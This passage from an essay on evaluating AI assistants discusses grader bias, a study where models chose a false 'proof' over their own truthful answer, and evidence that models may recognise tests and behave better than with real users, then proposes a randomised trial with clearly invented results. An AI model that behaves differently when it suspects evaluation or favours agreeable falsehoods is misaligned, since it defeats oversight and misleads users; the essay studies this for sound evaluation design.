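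AI graders may also favour replies like their own, which Dekoninck and colleagues list as a known bias. GPT-5 Thinking had the highest score on Model Spec Evals and was also the grader, which doesn't prove bias but is a reason to repeat the grading with another company's model. Even with each developer's own model as the judge, *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) found inconsistencies of up to 20% when it compared 16 models with their developers' published rules.

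For this subject, a grader that rewards agreement would be worse than one that makes random mistakes. Petrov and colleagues had two models write four answers to each false theorem and then pick the best. The models often picked a "proof" over a truthful answer they had also written.

A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real user. The Decoder notes that Spiral-Bench doesn't tell the model that the conversation is role-play, but a model could guess this from a seeker who grows predictably stranger. These benchmarks provide only indirect evidence that this happens. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same kind of conversation through ChatGPT's website and through the API, the connection that programmers and most researchers use. GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API, as one would expect if it had recognised a test, but GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much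 harmful behaviour there. Differences in hidden instructions or filters could explain both results.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that one model's behaviour reversed between two tests of the same API connection two months apart. Whatever the cause, developers should test the product that people use, and test it again after each update.

The paired test partly protects against models that recognise it. If a model becomes more critical because it suspects a test, it will raise more false alarms on the sound drafts. It could still read those drafts more carefully than it reads the manager's. To check for this, specialists could review a sample of real conversations, with the users' permission, and compare the error rates.

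### A trial with real novices

None of these methods shows whether the manager ends up with a better paper or a better understanding of statistics. Researchers could find out with a randomised trial:

1. They recruit people with little training in statistics and give each one a set of records and a question, such as which patients will miss appointments. Half of the record sets contain a trap like the 90% attendance rate, and in the other half the obvious method works.
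2. Everyone takes a statistics test without AI and, before seeing the result, estimates their score.
3. The researchers randomly assign people to an ordinary assistant, an assistant that adds a general warning about beginners, an assistant that gives a reasoned verdict and suggests a check, or no AI.
4. People work on the question for two weeks and submit a report. They say how sure they are that its conclusion is right.
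5. They estimate how they would score on a new test without AI, then take it. They take another one a month later.
6. Specialists grade the reports without knowing who had which assistant.
7. The researchers record who ran a check, who asked another person or a different assistant, and who stopped using the one they had.

*Designing Against Deskilling* is a good model for the basic design because it had a preregistered plan, a group without AI and an unaided test, though that test came straight after practice. The delay matters because people can often repeat what they read a day earlier. Steps 4 and 5 have separate questions about the report and the test because someone can judge one well and the other badly. The record sets without a trap are included to reveal false alarms.

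The next table shows invented results for the three groups with an assistant. The test has 20 questions, and people estimate their score just before taking it.

| Assistant | Estimated score | Unaided score | Overestimation | Sound reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 | 9 | 4 | 40% |
| General warning | 9 | 9 | 0 | 40% |
| Verdict and check | 13 | 12 | 1 | 60% |

If the researchers looked only at confidence, they would pick the warning because it eliminated overestimation, even though the people who got it knew no more statistics than those with the ordinary assistant and just as many of their reports were flawed. The warning improved their calibration but may not have improved their sensitivity. People who got a verdict and a check were as confident as those with the ordinary assistant, and their confidence was better justified.

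Lowering people's confidence can do harm that doesn't show up in the average quality of their reports. Suppose that out of 100 people with the ordinary assistant, 90 submit a report and 36 of the reports are sound. Out of 100 people who get the warning, 60 submit a report and 30 are sound. The share of sound reports rises from 40% to 50%, but there are six fewer sound reports. The researchers should therefore count everyone they assigned, including those who gave up, and ask people why they left, because someone who drops a hopeless method after checking it has made good use of the assistant.

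The record of who checked their work is useful because it shows what people did with the advice. It isn't enough on its own either, because a person can run the right check and misread the result. In the manager's case, the researchers would want to know whether she counted the missed appointments that her program found and changed the paper afterwards.

A trial like this is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sound reports from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 385 people in each group, or 1,540 in all, plus extra to allow for dropouts. Developers couldn't repeat it for every update, so they would still usually rely on the paired drafts. They could run the trial once with assistants like A and B to see whether scores on the paired drafts predict how well novices do. If novices do no better with B than with A, a good score on the paired drafts is not worth training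 for.
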